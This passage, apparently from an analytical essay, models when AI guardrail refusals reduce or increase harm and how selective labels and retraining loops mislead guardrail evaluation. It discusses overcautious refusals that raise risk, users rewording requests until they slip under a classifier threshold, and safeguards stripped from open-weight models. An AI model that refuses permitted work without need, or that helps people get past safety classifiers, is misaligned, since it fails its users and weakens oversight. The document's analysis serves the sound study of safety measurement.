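To calculate h_R, first ignore users who retry with the same model, since each retry is a new request with its own verdict. Let d be the share of refused users who go elsewhere, h_E the probability of harm among them, and h_G the probability of harm among those who give up. Then:

h_R = d × h_E + (1 − d) × h_G

If giving up is harmless, this simplifies to h_R = d × h_E. A refusal then reduces harm when d × h_E is less than h_A and increases it when d × h_E is greater.

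The table applies this to the exploit request, where h_A = 0.30. It leaves out the engineers who give up and patch the flaw too late.

| Alternative source | Share who go there (d) | Harm among them (h_E) | h_R | Change in harm per thousand requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and forums | 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 250 fewer cases |
| An equally capable model | 50% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 150 fewer cases |
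| An equally capable model that everyone uses | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | No change |
| A model that also helps to choose targets | 90% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 60 more cases |

When giving up is harmless, a refusal can increase harm only if the alternative is more dangerous than the answer it replaces. But giving up can also cause harm. In the sedative example, where h_A is 0.02, suppose half of the refused users find equally good advice elsewhere and the other half stop the drug abruptly, with a 14% risk of serious harm. Then h_R = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.08, so refusing quadruples the risk even though the alternative source is as safe as the model.

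The users who leave may also be unusually dangerous. Suppose a guardrail refuses 1,000 users, of whom 10 are malicious. Half of the malicious users would cause harm if helped by the model or an equally capable alternative, and no one else would. Approving everyone would lead to 5 cases of harm. After the refusal, 20% of the benign users and 9 of the 10 malicious ones go elsewhere, about 21% of the total. A developer who assumed that these users were typical would expect them to cause about one case of harm. But the 9 malicious users cause 4.5 cases on average, so the refusal prevents only half a case instead of four. The developer therefore has to estimate h_E for the users who leave.

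### What open-weight models change

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it. Its developer can't watch how people use it or take back the copies, and users can remove its safeguards. As open-weight models become more capable, h_E rises towards h_A and refusals by other companies prevent less harm. In the table, replacing search engines with an equally capable model cuts the benefit from 250 cases to 150, even if no more users leave.

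When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described the danger of "uplift", meaning help that malicious actors could not get from other sources and could use to cause serious harm. In the terms used here, uplift is roughly h_A − h_E. A refusal can still prevent harm when uplift is zero, because some people won't make the effort to switch to another source. A casual criminal might give up, but a well-funded group probably won't, so its d is close to 1 and refusing it prevents little more harm than the uplift.

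This is one reason for Anthropic to block attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities by training another model on its answers. The company worries that someone could release the resulting model without suitable safeguards. Blocking one attempt may prevent little immediate harm, but it helps keep h_E low for many later refusals.

There appear to be no published measurements of d or h_E for refused users of AI models. Chat logs stop when the user leaves. The evidence that people switch is anecdotal. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it said some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Neither statement shows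 how many people left or what they did next. Measuring either would require an experiment that follows users after the verdict.

### Sending the request to a weaker model

A company can give refused users a reason to stay by offering them an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic's Fable 5 sent blocked cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and with this fallback it performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar fallback that may send suspected cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2.

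With routing, the users who stay receive help, so their risk is that of the weaker model's answer, h_W:

h_R = d × h_E + (1 − d) × h_W

Suppose that half of users go elsewhere after an outright refusal but only 10% do after routing, and that h_W = 0.08. If the alternative is a search engine with h_E = 0.10, routing raises h_R from 0.05 to about 0.08, because many people who would have given up now get some help. If the alternative is an equally capable model with h_E = 0.30, routing lowers h_R from 0.15 to about 0.10, because fewer people switch to that more dangerous model.

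Routing a request to a weaker model makes the most sense when users can easily find good alternatives elsewhere. It also keeps users where the company can see their later requests. Outright refusal is safer when the alternatives are poor and even the weaker model would help a criminal. The better choice can differ between biology and cybersecurity, and it can change whenever someone releases a new open-weight model.

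### When benign users leave first

Refusals also change who keeps using a service. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 10 of them malicious. In each round of refusals, 20% of the remaining benign users leave, but all the malicious users stay.

| Round | Benign users | Malicious users | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 990 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 792 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 634 | 10 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 507 | 10 | 1.9% |

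An estimator that assumed from the start that 2% of users were malicious would have doubled the true share of 1%. After three rounds, its estimate is almost exactly right. The estimator has not changed, but its refusals have driven away almost half of the benign users, while the number of malicious users has stayed the same. If the developers respond to the higher malicious share by refusing more, benign users may leave even faster. If 20% of the remaining benign users leave each round, the malicious share passes 10% after 11 rounds.

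More generally, let b be the share of benign users who leave in each round and m the share of malicious ones. Each round multiplies the odds that a remaining user is malicious by:

(1 − m) / (1 − b)

In the example, this is 1/0.8, or 1.25. The loop reverses if malicious users leave faster than other users, as they might if they know of a model that never refuses. If 40% of them leave in each round, their share falls to about 0.4% after three rounds. The estimator then appears to greatly overestimate harm, although the malicious users who left may be doing just as much harm elsewhere.

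Nobody seems to have measured b and m, but Kireyev's results for GPT-4o give a hint. A refusal reduced further messages by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but only 2.9 points in a sample weighted towards risky requests. This fits a loop in which benign users leave first. But users who send risky requests aren't necessarily malicious, and users who end a conversation may still keep using the service.

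Verified access can raise the malicious share of users in the ordinary tier without driving anyone away. If 400 of the 990 benign users move to a separate tier for vetted professionals, the 10 malicious users make up about 1.7% of those who remain. More suspicion is then justified in the ordinary tier, and the professionals still get help. The other benign users are worse off because the guardrail now treats them as part of a riskier group.

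A company that tracks only the malicious share can't tell whether attacks have increased or benign users have left or changed tier. It should also track the number of malicious users it detects. If its detection hasn't changed, that number would stay at about 10 in the second case.

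## Why can accuracy after deployment mislead, and what does retraining do?

When a guardrail refuses a request, nobody sees what would have happened if it had approved the request. The available records are easy to misread, and retraining can build that misreading into the next version of the estimator.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get an outcome label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a close relative, verification bias, which makes a test's measured accuracy wrong because doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they selected for further testing. The standard example in machine learning is bail. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems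 in Social Systems* (2025) explains, nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists many other fields with the problem, including social media content moderation, which is close to what guardrails do.

The missing labels affect some comparisons more than others. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour recalls advising a microlending company that wanted to test an AI system on its loan officers' past decisions. When an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but there was no such record for loans that an officer had refused and the AI would have approved.

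The same is true when a company replaces one guardrail with another. The company can use the outcomes of past approvals to check whether a stricter version's extra refusals make sense, but it has no outcomes for the requests that a more lenient version would newly approve. D'Amour explains that the resulting uncertainty is proportional to the share of cases that the old system refused and the new one would approve. If that share is 2% of all requests, the new version could add harm in anywhere from 0% to 2% of all requests.

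Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that the error measured on labelled cases can differ from the true error however large the sample.

A lender knows the result of refusing an applicant, who cannot default on a loan that was never made. A guardrail's developers may not know the result of a refusal, because a refused user can still cause harm with help from elsewhere. They may therefore lack both h_A and h_R for the requests they refuse. But developers have the advantage that they can log everything the guardrail used and rerun a new version on old requests, whereas loan officers act on impressions they never write down.

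### Scores on fixed prompts

Common guardrail tests avoid missing labels by instead measuring how well a guardrail separates harmful content from safe content. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines two typical error rates: the share of harmful content that a guardrail accepts and the share of safe content that it rejects. It also uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged content that is harmful) with recall (the share of harmful content that gets flagged).

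Developers calculate these metrics on a fixed set of prompts labeled in advance, so every prompt has a label whatever the guardrail's verdict. This is a sensible way to compare classifiers, but the labels describe the content, not what people do after the verdict. Suppose two companies use the same guardrail. One company's users give up after a refusal, while the other's all switch to an equally capable model without safeguards. The guardrail has the same F1 score at both companies, although its refusals prevent a great deal of harm at the first and none at the second.

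### A harmful model that scores well

Outcomes measured after deployment can mislead too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because it has side effects. It reserves the treatment for patients with the best chance of surviving six months, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now turns away the patients who would benefit and treats those who don't.

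Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with treatment and 30 without it. The new policy therefore leads to 20 more deaths within six months.

A standard accuracy check would show an improvement. The AUC, or area under the curve, rises from 0.55 to 0.65 because the policy has widened the gap between the two groups. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

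Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful for a group if the group's expected outcome is worse than under the old policy. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC, which measures how well it ranks people, stays the same or rises after deployment. This differs from the usual meaning, in which a prediction makes itself more likely to come true.

These results assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as whether the tumour grows fast. They also assume that the old policy treated everyone or no one, the new policy treats only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. In simulations that met these assumptions, models could be both harmful and self-fulfilling even when treatment effects were not extreme, and some gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

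### When a worse score is good news

For a guardrail, refusing a request corresponds to giving treatment. Suppose a company used to approve every request and now refuses those its estimator rates as high-risk. According to the paper's table of cases, a higher AUC after deployment then means the refusals did harm, and a lower AUC means they helped.

The example below has 1,000 routine requests, which the guardrail still approves, and 1,000 high-risk requests, which it now refuses. The estimator ranks the requests in the same order throughout.

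| Situation | Harm from routine requests | Harm from high-risk requests | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: all approved | 30 | 200 | 0.71 |
| After: refusals prevent harm | 30 | 20 | 0.45 |
| After: refusals add harm | 30 | 350 | 0.76 |

Only the high-risk group gets a new verdict, so if the gap between the groups widens, the high-risk group must be doing worse. When the refusals prevent 180 cases of harm, the estimator ranks requests worse than chance. A company that rolled back the guardrail because of its low AUC would bring back those 180 cases.

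The rule reverses if the company used to refuse everything in a category and now approves the low-risk requests. A higher AUC then means the newly approved group is doing better, so the change helped.

Few companies fit either description. Most already have a guardrail that refuses some requests and approves others, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such mixed policies to future work. Users who leave or reword their requests also change the mix of cases. The calculation also requires knowing what happened after refusals, which companies often can't see. The paper recommends its table only for working out afterwards whether a model did damage, not for evaluating new ones. It does show that a change in AUC has no fixed meaning. Even so, it notes that American and European guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance.

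### Calibrated before and after

Calibration can mislead in a similar way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, the treatment does not change or the change does not affect outcomes.

In the example above, the estimator gives the high-risk requests a 0.20 probability of harm, which was correct while the company approved them. If 20% of them still end in harm once the guardrail refuses them, the refusals have not reduced harm. A developer could present the results from before and after deployment as proof that the estimator is reliable, when they show that the guardrail has no effect.

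This result does not apply when different kinds of request share a score. The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues relies on an unchanged mix of cases and on the yes-or-no feature, which ensures that each score belongs to one group. Suppose the estimator gives 0.20 to two equally common kinds of request, and this is the correct risk for both if the guardrail approves them. Refusal lowers the risk to 0.05 for one kind and raises it to 0.35 for the other. The average is still 0.20, so the estimator looks calibrated before and after the refusals, even though they changed the risk for every request.

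The result also doesn't cover an estimator that gives separate probabilities of harm for approval and refusal. Both estimates can be accurate before and after deployment, and the guardrail can still prevent harm.

### The retraining cycle

Developers who see that the estimate of 0.20 no longer matches the outcomes may retrain the estimator on the latest outcomes. If they don't record the verdict, the guardrail can alternate between refusing and approving, as described earlier. The table shows the effect when h_A = 0.20, h_R = 0.02, C = 0.10 and each version of the estimator handles a thousand requests.

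| Version | Estimate | Verdict | Cases of harm | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | Refuse | 20 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | Approve | 200 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | Refuse | 20 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.02 | Approve | 200 | 0.20 |

Every version correctly describes its training data but is wrong once deployed. With retraining, harm averages 110 cases per thousand requests, compared with 20 if the developers had kept version 1.

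Keeping all the earlier outcomes doesn't solve the problem if the data still leave out the verdicts. In that case, the estimates after version 1 are 0.02, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.11. They approach 0.10, but the verdict keeps changing. In the long run, about 44% of versions approve, and harm averages about 100 cases per thousand. The larger dataset makes the estimate look stable, but the guardrail still loses almost half of its protection.

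Scotland's health service has had to plan for this problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts a person's risk of emergency hospital admission over the next year. Family doctors have had access to version 3 since about 2012 and may give extra care to patients with high scores. Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained version 4 on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors were already using version 3 (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024). If a risk factor led to high scores and the extra care prevented admissions, that factor may look harmless in the new data. Version 4 would then underestimate the risk for patients with that factor, and care might go to others instead. The researchers identified this danger before deployment but did not measure its size.

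One proposed fix is to show doctors the higher of the two scores, which makes the predictions slightly less accurate. In the guardrail example, the guardrail would use 0.20 instead of 0.02, so it would keep refusing and the cycle would stop. However, if developers do this with every new version, estimates can never fall, so one mistaken high estimate would permanently block a kind of request.

### When refusing confirms the refusal

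Retraining can also settle on the wrong verdict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who gets ECMO, which uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. Hospitals offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of these decisions, the developers retrain the model, and its prediction for such patients falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but nobody finds out whether it could now save these patients.

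The same can happen with the question about coming off a sedative, where refusing is more dangerous than approving. If a guardrail starts by refusing, harm follows in 8% of cases. The guardrail learns an estimate of 8%, which is above its 5% threshold, so it refuses again. Its forecast matches the observed harm rate every time, and the data contain no evidence that approving would be safer.

Fybish and Susnjak cite an example of this danger from medical research, where self-fulfilling predictions influenced resuscitation decisions and so affected how many patients survived.

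### If nobody sees harm after a refusal

Both examples assume that the developers can observe what happens after a refusal. If they can't, they might count every refused request as harmless. This restarts the cycle and makes it worse, because the next version is trained to predict no risk from the most dangerous requests.

They might instead leave refused requests out of the training data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses an artificial lending example to show how badly this can go. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten belong to one group and the rest to another, and the model has a single setting, which can favour the smaller group only by marking down the larger one. A model trained on everyone favours neither group. But if the first version favours the smaller group even slightly, the lender accepts only that group and sees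 all its members repay. The next version then favours that group as strongly as the setting allows. This happens even though the applicants don't react to the model.

A third option is to keep the old estimate for any request the guardrail refuses. Overestimates of harm then last longer than underestimates. When an estimate is too low, the guardrail approves the request, harm follows, and the developers can correct the estimate. But an estimate that is too high leads to a refusal, which produces no evidence that the estimate was wrong. Over many versions, mistaken refusals will tend to accumulate.

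Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving each rejected case a range of possible probabilities and training against the worst case within that range. Outcomes from similar accepted cases narrow the range. In a simulated lending market with 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closer than the alternatives to a model with access to every outcome. Training on cases accepted by earlier versions of the model as well as the latest one made almost no difference.

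The method may suit guardrails less well than lenders because it needs a limit on how much the probability can differ between similar cases. Two loan applicants with nearly equal credit scores probably carry similar risks, but changing a few words can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one. The ranges would then stay wide, and a guardrail that relied on their upper ends would refuse many requests.

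### Prevented harm is not a false alarm

Outcomes after a refusal can also misrepresent how often the guardrail is mistaken. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If the doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure stays up, an ordinary evaluation counts the warning as a false alarm. Models whose warnings lead to the most effective treatment can therefore appear the least accurate.

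In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) altered patient records to simulate doctors treating more of the patients flagged by a published hospital model, with some of those treatments working. The model's AUC fell sharply, although its predictions had not changed. They warn that a hospital could respond by updating or abandoning a model that works.

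A guardrail's records have the same ambiguity:

| Record | Tempting reading | What it could also mean |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, no harm | False alarm | The refusal prevented harm |
| Refused, harm | Correct detection | The refusal failed to help, or caused the harm |
| Approved, no harm | Correct approval | A risky request ended well by luck |
| Approved, harm | Missed danger | The estimate was right, and a small risk came true |

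In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 refused requests ended in harm. Counting the other 980 as false alarms gives the guardrail a precision of 2%. If it had approved them all, 200 would have ended in harm, so its precision is really 20% and there were 800 false alarms. Recall is misleading too. Flagged requests accounted for only 20 of the 50 observed cases of harm, a recall of 40%, but without the refusals they would have accounted for 200 of 230, or 87%.

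Ansari and colleagues correct precision by adding back the harm that the intervention prevented. For the guardrail, the calculation is:

observed harm after refusal + harm prevented = 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20

The correction requires an estimate of how much harm the refusals prevented, which selective labels don't provide. Hospitals can sometimes get the equivalent figure from separate studies of the treatment, but developers would themselves have to measure the effect of refusals. Until then, they should report a refusal followed by no harm as unresolved.

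### Keeping the verdict with the outcome

The most basic fix is to store each outcome with the verdict that preceded it. Developers should record the specific kind of refusal, because each kind has its own h_R. After a warning, they should also record whether the user went ahead.

The developers can then train the estimate of h_A only on approvals and the estimate of h_R only on refusals. In the retraining cycle, the estimates then stay at 0.20 for h_A and 0.02 for h_R, so the guardrail keeps refusing. For the sedative question, the records would show 8% harm after refusals and no data after approvals. The developers still couldn't tell which verdict is better, but they would know that they have no estimate of h_A, which a single estimate of 0.08 would hide.

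Adding the verdict as an input can still mislead a model. Doctors treat the sickest patients most, so a model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger. Ansari and colleagues warn that it may then predict a higher risk because a patient received treatment, which makes its predictions match the outcomes even less. The old guardrail that refused every criminal and approved every engineer left similarly misleading records, in which refusing seemed to make no difference.

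The estimator therefore also needs the information the guardrail used to reach its verdict. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models of this kind, which predict a patient's outcome under a given treatment after adjusting for the differences between treated and untreated patients. A guardrail's complete logs should make this adjustment easier than it is in a hospital, except when human reviewers decided for reasons they did not record.

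Even perfect logs can't show the outcomes of a verdict the guardrail never gave. Under a fixed threshold, every request with the same estimate gets the same verdict, so the developers may have thousands of refusals for one kind of request and no approvals to compare them with. An older version with a higher threshold may have approved some. If not, someone has to approve a few requests that the guardrail would refuse. Valdrighi and colleagues faced the same limit, and in one experiment they estimated the missing quantity from a small group of applicants whom the simulated lender accepted at random.

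## How can the effect of a verdict be measured?

The effect of refusing a given kind of request is the probability of harm if it is approved minus the probability of harm if it is refused, h_A − h_R. Developers can measure the effect of a warning against an approval in the same way. Nobody can observe either effect for a single request, because each request gets only one verdict, so developers have to compare groups of requests that are alike in everything except the verdict.

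### What ordinary logs leave open

A guardrail with a fixed threshold gives identical requests identical verdicts, so any two requests with different verdicts also differ in content. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that the effect of a prediction is not identified in this situation, meaning that more than one answer fits the data perfectly. For example, if 5% of refused exploit requests end in harm, the refusals may have cut the risk from 30%, or they may have had no effect.

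Giving a model the past predictions as an extra input can increase its errors. In a simulation based on US census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues trained a model on 200,000 records in which the other inputs fully determined the earlier prediction. In the fitted model, the outcome depended only on that prediction. When a new predictor replaced the old one, the fitted model made larger errors than a model trained without the predictions. A small amount of random noise in the recorded predictions solved the problem.

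Randomness helps because the verdict then doesn't depend on the request. If a guardrail approves a random 5% of exploit requests and refuses the rest, what happens after the approvals shows the effect of approving. Kireyev's comparison of chat users relied on this kind of randomness, which arose by accident.

A threshold can also help, because the verdict changes abruptly at C while the requests on either side of it differ only slightly.

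Without randomness or a threshold, developers must assume something about the form of the effect. Suppose harm would otherwise rise in a straight line with some feature of a request, the prediction follows a curve, and the prediction's effect is proportional to its size. Any curve in the outcomes must then come from the prediction. For a guardrail with two verdicts, the equivalent assumption is that a refusal changes the risk by the same amount for every request. This is implausible because refusing makes the exploit request safer and the sedative question more dangerous.

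### Assigning verdicts by coin flip

*Actions Have Consequences* turns randomisation into a formal test. The researchers assign each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin flip, wait for the outcome, and use a chi-squared test to check whether the event followed one prediction more often than the other. In a guardrail, the coin flip would determine whether a request is approved or refused. Comparing outcomes by the classifier's own predictions would not work, because a good classifier makes the two groups as different as possible.

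The paper found no dataset made for studying such effects, so it added simulated effects to six ordinary datasets, on breast cancer, diabetes, census incomes, Kickstarter projects, Titanic passengers and loans. The test reliably detected strong effects using a tenth of a dataset. It often missed weak ones, particularly when one outcome was much more common than the other. In the simplest simulation, 10 cases per group were enough when the two probabilities were far apart, but 10,000 were too few when they were nearly equal.

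The paper also used real data from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but there was no sign of an effect in the women's data (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000.

The test compares overall averages, so it can miss effects that cancel out, such as when refusing lowers the risk for one kind of request and raises it equally for another. A positive result shows that verdicts change the risk, but they may still change it when the result is negative. Developers should test each kind of request separately.

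Randomising verdicts is acceptable only if every verdict a user might receive would be acceptable. For example, someone who asks how to reset the password on an old router may be its owner or a neighbour, but little harm is likely either way. Developers could randomly give such users a plain answer, an answer with a warning, or a refusal. For more dangerous requests, they could refuse everyone and randomise only the wording. Half the people who ask for exploit code might get a moral reason for the refusal, and the other half only the category and the next step. This would test whether accusatory wording makes users more persistent without releasing any code, but it would not measure h_A. In both designs, developers should keep each user in the same group, because someone who retries could otherwise end up in more than one.

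### How many requests a test needs

To compare two probabilities of harm, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real difference of this size four times in five.

| Harm in the two groups | Requests per group | Expected cases of harm in total |
|---|---|---|
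| 20% and 2% | 44 | 10 |
| 3% and 2% | 3,800 | 190 |
| 30% and 28% | 8,100 | 4,700 |
| 2 and 1 in a million | 23.5 million | 70 |

The formula in *Actions Have Consequences* gives only about 1,870 requests per group for comparing rates of 3% and 2%, because it leaves out statistical power. With groups of that size, the expected result falls at the cut-off for significance, so the test would miss the difference about half the time.

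Large effects can be measured with few requests. If refusing cuts the risk from 20% to 2%, fewer than a hundred requests should be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a doubling of a rare harm takes about 70 cases of harm, and the harm's rarity only determines how many requests it takes to reach them. A popular service might well receive 47 million requests of one kind, but if the harm is a catastrophe, the experiment succeeds only after about 70 catastrophes, about 23 of which the safer verdict would have prevented.

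Developers could not justify a smaller experiment either, because it would be unacceptable to approve, as a test, even one request that they believe might help someone kill thousands of people. A million approvals without a catastrophe would also prove little, because the risk per approval could still be as high as three in a million, at the 95% confidence level.

### Just above and just below the threshold

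With a threshold of C = 0.10, the guardrail approves a request scored 0.099 and refuses one scored 0.101, although the two are probably very similar. Comparing many such pairs comes close to a randomised experiment without changing any verdicts. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied this method to 412 million Facebook comments. They point out that a randomised experiment would have left harmful comments in place, and malicious users could have exploited the gaps. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. If a comment scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned its author.

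The thresholds did not fully determine what was deleted, because user reports and other systems also had an effect. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the probability of deletion. A guardrail with several layers would need the same correction. Suppose 10% of requests just below C and 90% of those just above it are refused, and harm falls from 6% to 4%. Refusal then reduces harm by 0.02/0.80, or 2.5 percentage points.

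Among first-time offenders, deleting a comment reduced the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next seven days by 0.12 per user, compared with an average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. This effect lasted for at least 28 days. Users also commented less at first, but that effect faded. Hiding a comment had no clear effect. These results are encouraging evidence that a firm verdict can change later behaviour, but the outcome includes only comments that Facebook's own systems hid or deleted, so a user who learned to make threats that the classifier missed would appear to have improved.

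The design measures the effect only near the threshold. A guardrail's developers would learn what effect refusal has when a request's estimated risk is about 10%, but almost nothing about its effect at 60%. The design also fails if users can control which side of the threshold their requests fall on. Someone who rewords a request until it passes may end up just below C, so the approved group will contain a larger share of persistent users. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used each user's first comment near a threshold in the study period, and developers could similarly use first requests, although a user may have learned what to write before the study began.

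Even a large dataset may not show whether a verdict changed the outcome. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied a system that warned schools which students were likely to drop out. The system ranked students well. Nearly 97% of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk. Using data on more than 200,000 students, the paper estimated that a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the label may have had no effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response, so even a clear effect would have been hard to explain or copy.

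Developers can make the comparison at the threshold truly random by adding a little noise to each estimate. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, proposed this for large systems whose engineers can't trace every feedback loop or safely switch the predictor off, and piloted it in a search engine. They measured how the noise changed the system's later predictions, whereas a guardrail's developers would measure how it changed harm. With noise of up to 0.01 either way, a request scored 0.095 would sometimes be refused, but one scored 0.60 would always be refused. More noise measures the effect more precisely and covers a wider range of requests, but, as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes, it also worsens the predictions the system acts on.

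### Groups without the guardrail

Medical researchers have proposed holdout groups of patients whose doctors never see the risk score, mainly so that the score can be retrained on people it hasn't affected. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) argues that if the holdout group is chosen randomly, comparing it with the other patients also shows the score's effect, because the two groups are otherwise the same on average.

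Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculated how large such a group should be. If it is too small, the retrained score is inaccurate for everyone else, but a larger group leaves more people without the score's benefits. In their example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent, the best size was about 10,000 of 400,000 pregnancies over five years, or 2.6%. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the total harm under this approach grows more slowly than the population. If the score is never updated, or is retrained on patients it has affected, the total harm grows at least in proportion to the population.

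A holdout group for a guardrail would be much harder to justify than one for pregnant women, who still get ordinary care from doctors trying to protect them even without a score. Without the guardrail, a user who asks for exploit code gets it, and the harm may fall on a stranger who never agreed to take part. Using volunteers would not solve this, because people who want to cause harm have the strongest reason to volunteer. Requests that the guardrail approves cannot serve as the holdout group either, because they are the ones it classified as safe. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make the same point about patients who had a score but no treatment.

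They also concede that in some settings leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, so less accurate scores have to be accepted. Catastrophic misuse is such a setting. For milder harms, a small holdout group could be worthwhile, and it would resemble the erased answers that a counterfactual oracle learns from.

Developers would also have to repeat the experiment as the guardrail changes. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier trial to calculate bounds on a new model's effect. One of its assumptions is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one, other things being equal. Guardrails can violate this assumption. For example, a guardrail may correctly flag a question about a sedative as risky and refuse it, and the refusal may lead the user to stop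 the drug abruptly.

### When users affect one another

All these comparisons assume that one user's verdict doesn't affect another user's outcome. Suppose harm follows 20% of approvals and would follow 2% of refusals if the guardrail refused everyone. In an experiment that refuses half the users, some approved users post their answers on a forum, where half of the refused users find them. The risk after a refusal rises to 11%. The experiment therefore shows that refusal reduces the risk by 9 percentage points, although refusing everyone would reduce it by 18.

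Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that changing the prediction for one person can have a different effect from deploying a new model for everyone. A verdict on one person can also improve how others behave. On Facebook, deleting a comment in a short thread reduced later rule-breaking by other participants, who had received no warning.

Assigning the same verdict to a whole company or online community keeps more of this influence inside each group. The experiment must then be larger, because members of a community resemble one another. With 50 users in each community and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, it needs about 13,000 requests per group instead of 3,800. Answers that spread across the internet would still reach both groups.

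An experiment also covers only the people who use the service at the time. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse how far results from an app's existing users apply to all its potential users when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, these reactions make the predictions look right among existing users but wrong in the wider population. For a guardrail, the people whose reactions matter most may have already left because of refusals.

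### Harm the company never sees

The sample sizes above assume that developers learn about every case of harm. If they learn about one case in ten, rates of 3% and 2% look like 0.3% and 0.2%, and each group needs about 39,000 requests instead of 3,800.

The error is worse if the company notices harm more often after one verdict than after the other. Suppose 20% of requests end in harm whatever the guardrail does. After an approval, the user's conversation helps the company trace 10% of the harmful cases. After a refusal, the user leaves and the company traces only 2% of them. Its records then show harm rates of 2% and 0.4%, so refusing appears to prevent four-fifths of the harm when it prevents none. Neither randomising the verdict nor using a larger sample corrects this.

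Developers need a source of outcome data that doesn't depend on the verdict. For some harms, they could match accounts to incident reports or insurance claims, if privacy law allows it. They could also pay volunteers to let researchers track their activity on other services after a refusal. This could measure how often ordinary users go elsewhere, but few criminals would sign up.

### Substitutes for an unacceptable experiment

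When developers can't observe the harm or can't allow it to happen, they can measure something that usually comes before it, such as whether a refused user tries again. Data on these proxy outcomes is quick to collect and plentiful. But a user who stops trying may have given up or found another model, and the proxy is the same in both cases.

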